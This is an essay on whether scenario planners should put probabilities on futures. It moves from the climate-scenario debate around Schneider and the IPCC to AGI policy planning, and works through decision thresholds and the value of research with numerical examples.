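In May 2001, the Stanford climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*). *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006) gives the fuller argument. Politicians have to weigh the climate against housing, security and health, and they can't do that if they know only how bad each outcome would be. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would be catastrophic, but nobody makes it a top priority, because the chance of one hitting the Earth is about one in 100 million a year. If scientists refuse to estimate the odds of their scenarios, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think.

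Other scientists soon assigned their own probabilities. To state a probability range for warming, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the scenarios as equally likely, according to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008). Schneider thought it ridiculous to call the egalitarian B1 as likely as A1FI, and asked audiences at his talks which was more probable. Of the thousands who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen chose B1. The votes show that hardly anyone in those rooms believed the odds were equal, though they are weak evidence about the year 2100.

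Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), which argued that scientists should research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They held that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones, and that experts who assign probabilities to a future they know nothing about replace real uncertainty with spurious opinion. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people change their behaviour in response to information about the future, which makes that behaviour largely impossible to predict.

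Schneider answered that probabilities for the future climate are subjective too, since nobody can yet check a model's projection for 2100 against what happens. He is right, but some subjective estimates rest on much more evidence than others. Researchers have compared climate models with temperature records going back to 1856 to estimate the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One such estimate, which Schneider cites, gives a 50 percent chance of 2°C or less and a 10 percent chance of 6.8°C or more. No comparable record shows how often societies turn egalitarian. A probability for B1 can still express a reasoned belief, but it is less informative than the warming estimate, and readers can't see that difference when both are given to one decimal place.

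The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Schneider accepted that any single scenario has practically no chance of coming true exactly as described. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, suggests assigning the likelihood instead to a "thick slice" of futures that resemble one scenario more than the others. It also points out that anyone who includes a scenario has already judged it likely enough to deserve attention, so refusing to state a number doesn't remove that judgement.

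Probabilities can help even when experts disagree about them. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) compares two probabilistic estimates of future warming. John Reilly and colleagues gave a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 4.5°C, while Wigley and Raper gave one of 1.7 to 4.9°C. The estimates differ at the low end, but 5.8°C is well above the upper limit of both.

### Later positions

Scenario planners have mostly avoided numerical probabilities. The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods In a "Science for Policy" Assessment* cites Paul Schoemaker and Kees van der Heijden among those who would replace quantitative forecasts with scenario planning where no data exist. Robinson, who coined the term "energy backcasting", defended openly normative scenarios without probabilities in a review of a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios*. Practitioners had developed such scenarios in the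 1970s in deliberate opposition to the energy forecasts of the time. Someone can study how a country could live without oil without knowing how likely that is, but a government deciding whether to try needs to know.

On the other side, Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that decision-makers who don't know how strong the experts' evidence is have to guess, and that the experts have failed them if they guess wrong. The debate continues, and the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) attempts what the IPCC declined to do in 2000.

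Van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise. They kept the IPCC's storylines without probabilities, but assigned probabilities to quantities such as population and oil resources within each storyline. Economic growth over a century is hard to put odds on because it depends on whether globalisation continues, but the likely range is narrower within a storyline where globalisation proceeds quickly. They ran their energy model 750 times and found that, without climate policy, emissions over the century came to between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Readers still have to decide which storyline to believe, but they can see how much of the uncertainty depends on that choice.

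Nakicenovic had meanwhile joined Robert Lempert, whose robust decision making starts from the policies instead of the probabilities. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), they and their colleagues ask how likely a bad future would have to be before people should abandon one policy for another. For example, an analyst might find that policy A is better than policy B for anyone who thinks warming from doubled carbon dioxide is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it.

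Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this approach still depends on subjective judgement, because somebody has to choose the models, the ranges and the policies to compare. They also think agreeing on probabilities first works better when science can define a problem tightly, or when there is little opportunity to hedge against several dangers at once.

### How AI strategists handle it

Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, recommends scenario planning because it distrusts forecasts of AI. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a tournament on threats to humanity, specialists and skilled forecasters argued for months, with rewards for persuading each other, and still did not converge on the risk from AI.

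Its method starts from "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine which policies make sense, such as when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe. Three arrival times and three levels of difficulty give nine scenarios. Looking at the parameters together matters because they interact. Someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if safety is easy.

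Choosing a few scenarios to study can still rely on forecasts. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kyle Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters, whose values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues narrowed these to four by surveying experts about what they expected and looking for clusters in the answers. The four scenarios are therefore only as accurate, as predictions, as those experts' expectations.

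Planners also need forecasts at the end of the process. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners will then have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely. But planners only need to know whether a scenario is likely enough to act on, which depends on what is at stake. For example, homeowners buy fire insurance even though a year without a fire is far more likely than a year with one.

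RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, discusses in more detail how forecasts and scenarios can work together. Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did the primary drafting from outlines supplied by researchers, who checked and revised the drafts. The researchers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and each co-author then checked every reference.

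Checks like these are better at catching false facts than weak arguments. The researchers also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, although three of those organisations made the models that wrote the drafts. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. But the models learned from existing writing about AI, so the report's agreement with that literature adds little evidence.

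### Is AGI like an attack on Taiwan?

RAND's researchers want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, then prepare for those that are plausible, consequential and challenging. They compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. They argue that such events require comprehensive planning even if officials consider them unlikely, and that defence planners don't wait for agreement on how likely they are.

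The example of Taiwan supports having a plan for sudden AGI, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on carrying the plan out in advance. Around 1930, American officers drew up War Plan Red for a war with the British Empire, which hardly anyone expected, and this took little more than staff time. But no country can afford the forces for every war it can imagine, so when officials divide a defence budget they have to judge, at least roughly, which threats are more likely.

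Defence planners also know more about their scenarios than AGI planners do. They can count the ships and missiles around Taiwan, and terrorists had hijacked aircraft long before 2001. AGI planners have no comparable evidence, so they know less about the danger and which preparations would help.

Defence professionals also disagree about probabilities, and some analysts avoid precise numbers for fear of biasing the people they advise. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorer estimators. This is a reason to get probabilities from people with a good record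 of estimating them rather than from a committee of ministers.

### Conditional forecasts and triggers

RAND's researchers think officials underuse forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows what a decision would change. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a new law would lower it. AI forecasters had noticed this problem before. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a small panel of experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) rated how to make forecasts useful for action among the most important research questions. RAND's researchers propose asking conditional questions, such as how soon AGI would arrive under different levels of investment or different diplomatic policies.

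The answers to these questions can mislead, because governments don't choose policies at random. In the invented example below, inspecting AI companies reduces the risk of a serious accident whether or not there are warning signs.

| Situation | Governments that inspect | Accident risk with inspections | Accident risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible warning signs | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| No warning signs | 20% | 5% | 10% |

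If the two situations are equally common, a forecaster should expect an accident in 25 percent of cases with inspections and 16 percent of cases without. Both numbers are correct, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from them that inspections cause accidents. Accidents are more common with inspections because governments mostly introduce inspections when there is already trouble. To learn what a policy does, officials should ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to adopt it.

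A government that can't act on today's forecast can decide in advance which developments would make it reconsider. RAND's summary recommends "clear reassessment triggers", but a later chapter warns against treating them as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. RAND concludes that such indicators should guide a continuing assessment. The same history suggests that officials easily ignore a milestone when nobody has a duty to respond. A government could require a named official, within 60 days of a trigger, either to change the plan or to publish the reasons for keeping it. This would leave the response open while making it harder to do nothing by default.

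Different policies need different triggers. RAND's researchers would base security measures on what AI systems can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can follow measured effects on jobs and wages. But a retraining programme or an unemployment fund takes years to legislate, so a government that waits for job losses before creating one will be too late to help the first people who need it.

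### When a threshold is enough

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. RAND's researchers also give the case against this. Excessive precaution takes money from present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so they are easy to overlook. Taken to its extreme, the argument for preparing early could also justify almost any precaution.

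A decision may require only a judgement about whether a scenario's probability is above a threshold, rather than a precise estimate. Suppose preparing for fast AI progress costs $10 million and avoids a loss of $60 million if progress is fast, but achieves nothing otherwise. If fast progress has probability *p*, preparing avoids an average loss of 60*p* million dollars. This is more than the cost of preparing when *p* is above one in six, or about 17 percent.

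| Chance of fast progress | Average loss avoided | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | −7 |
| 1 in 6 (about 17%) | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 18 | +8 |
| 40% | 24 | +14 |
| 60% | 36 | +26 |

If preparing for a scenario is justified once its probability passes a threshold between 5 and 30 percent, forecasters who put the chance at 30 percent and at 60 percent should both prepare, even though they disagree a great deal. More research to settle their dispute would not change this decision. Forecasts ranging from 5 to 40 percent fall on both sides of the threshold, so they don't settle whether to prepare.

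A planner can then work out what more research would be worth. Suppose the planner finds probabilities of 5 percent and 40 percent equally believable, and a study could show which is right. Without the study, the planner's overall estimate is 22.5 percent, and preparing gains 3.5 on average. With the study, the planner would prepare only if the answer is 40 percent, gaining 14 half the time, or 7 on average. The study is therefore worth up to 3.5, the difference between the two averages.

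Forecasters can also agree and be wrong. Forecasts of 18 and 25 percent both favour preparing, but a small shared error would reverse the choice. Such errors can be large. The *AI 2027* team found that AI research seemed to speed up far sooner than its model had allowed. Forecasts like these are therefore safe to rely on only when the decision has a wide margin, so that a difference of a few percentage points would not change it.

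### What else a strategy needs

The figure of 60 contains a value judgement. Counting only losses at home might reduce it to 30, which raises the threshold to 33 percent, while including losses abroad might increase it to 120, which lowers the threshold to 8 percent. RAND's researchers note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently. Schneider gave a similar warning about climate policy. A rich country may find it cheaper to adapt to warming than to prevent it, but that leaves the damage to poorer countries, which are less able to adapt. A strategy should therefore state whose losses it counts and who pays for the preparation, because otherwise people who disagree about values may argue about forecasts instead.

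If planners treat human extinction as an infinite loss, the probability threshold for acting falls to zero and any precaution is justified, however expensive. The same reasoning would justify two precautions that conflict with each other, so planners have to compare how much each one lowers the risk relative to its cost.

The decision also requires evidence that the preparation works. If preparing has only an even chance of avoiding the loss, it is worthwhile only when fast progress is more than 33 percent likely. Forecasts ranging from 30 to 60 percent then no longer all support preparing.

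A policy may change the probabilities it is responding to. A hospital can take the speed of AI progress as given, but the American government's decisions may affect it. Suppose an international agreement costs 10 and makes the loss of 60 less likely. Cutting the chance from 40 to 20 percent saves 12 on average, which is worth the cost, while cutting it from 20 to 10 percent saves only 6, which is not. A policy can also make the loss more likely. Suppose a government laboratory costs 10 and would halve the loss by studying dangerous systems, but would also speed up AI progress. If the chance of fast progress is 40 percent without the laboratory, the project does more harm than good if it raises that chance by more than about 7 percentage points.

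Ignoring this effect can make an argument circular. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes analysts who leave out high-emissions futures because they assume strict climate policy, then use the remaining milder scenarios to argue that strict policy is unnecessary. Someone planning AI strategy would make the same mistake by calling an accident unlikely because regulators will prevent it, then citing the low risk as a reason not to regulate.

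Waiting for better evidence can also make preparation less effective. Suppose that in a year the government will know whether progress is fast, but that preparation started then would avoid only half of the loss. Waiting gains 30 minus 10 if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, an average of 20*p*. Preparing now gains an average of 60*p* − 10, which is better only when *p* is above 25 percent. If a late start would avoid only a quarter of the loss, the threshold drops to about 18 percent. A minister who wants to wait should therefore say how much of the loss a late start could still avoid.

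The decision also depends on which steps the government can undo. If it could recover 6 of the 10 when progress proves slow, for example by moving trained staff to other work, preparing would be worthwhile at probabilities above about 7 percent. Planners who face forecasts of 5 to 40 percent should look for a more reversible version of the policy before they commission another forecast.

### A procedure that joins the three kinds

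A planner can use all three kinds of scenario for one decision.

1. Write down the decision, who will take it, whose gains and losses count, and how much they count.
2. Start from the goal and work back to several policies that could reach it. This is where **normative scenarios** enter. Mark every step that depends on someone else.
3. Write contrasting futures in which each of those policies might fail. These are the **exploratory scenarios**. Leave the planner's own decision out of them.
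4. Estimate how each policy would turn out in each future. Drop any policy that does no better than some other policy anywhere and does worse somewhere. If only one is left, it needs no probabilities to beat the others.
5. If several are left, calculate the probability at which the best choice changes, and record it before looking at any forecast.
6. Ask forecasters with a good record for the chance of the futures that matter, under each policy. This is where **predictive scenarios** enter, and only here.
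7. If the forecasts all lie on one side of the threshold by a good margin, act on them. If not, take the steps that are cheap to reverse, pay for research that could settle the choice, and set a date and triggers for a review.

Suppose a government is considering a team that could shut down a dangerous AI system, again at a cost of 10 to avoid a loss of 60. In the third step, its planners write a scenario in which the system runs in data centres abroad, where the team can't go. If they judge that this would happen in a third of the cases of fast progress, the team avoids a loss of only 40 on average when progress is fast. The probability of fast progress above which the team is worth its cost then rises from 17 to 25 percent. Forecasts of 30 to 60 percent are still above that threshold, but the lowest is now only 5 points above it. The exploratory scenario didn't provide a probability, but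 it showed the planners that they needed to estimate how likely the system was to be out of the team's reach, which they hadn't considered before.

Estimating the loss before seeing the forecast protects against wishful thinking. Planners who see the forecast first can adjust their estimate until their preferred policy comes out ahead. For the same reason, they should not tell the forecasters which answer would favour which policy. A recorded threshold does not account for futures left out of the third step, so Lempert and colleagues advise critics to ask which plausible models, values and strategies the analysts omitted.
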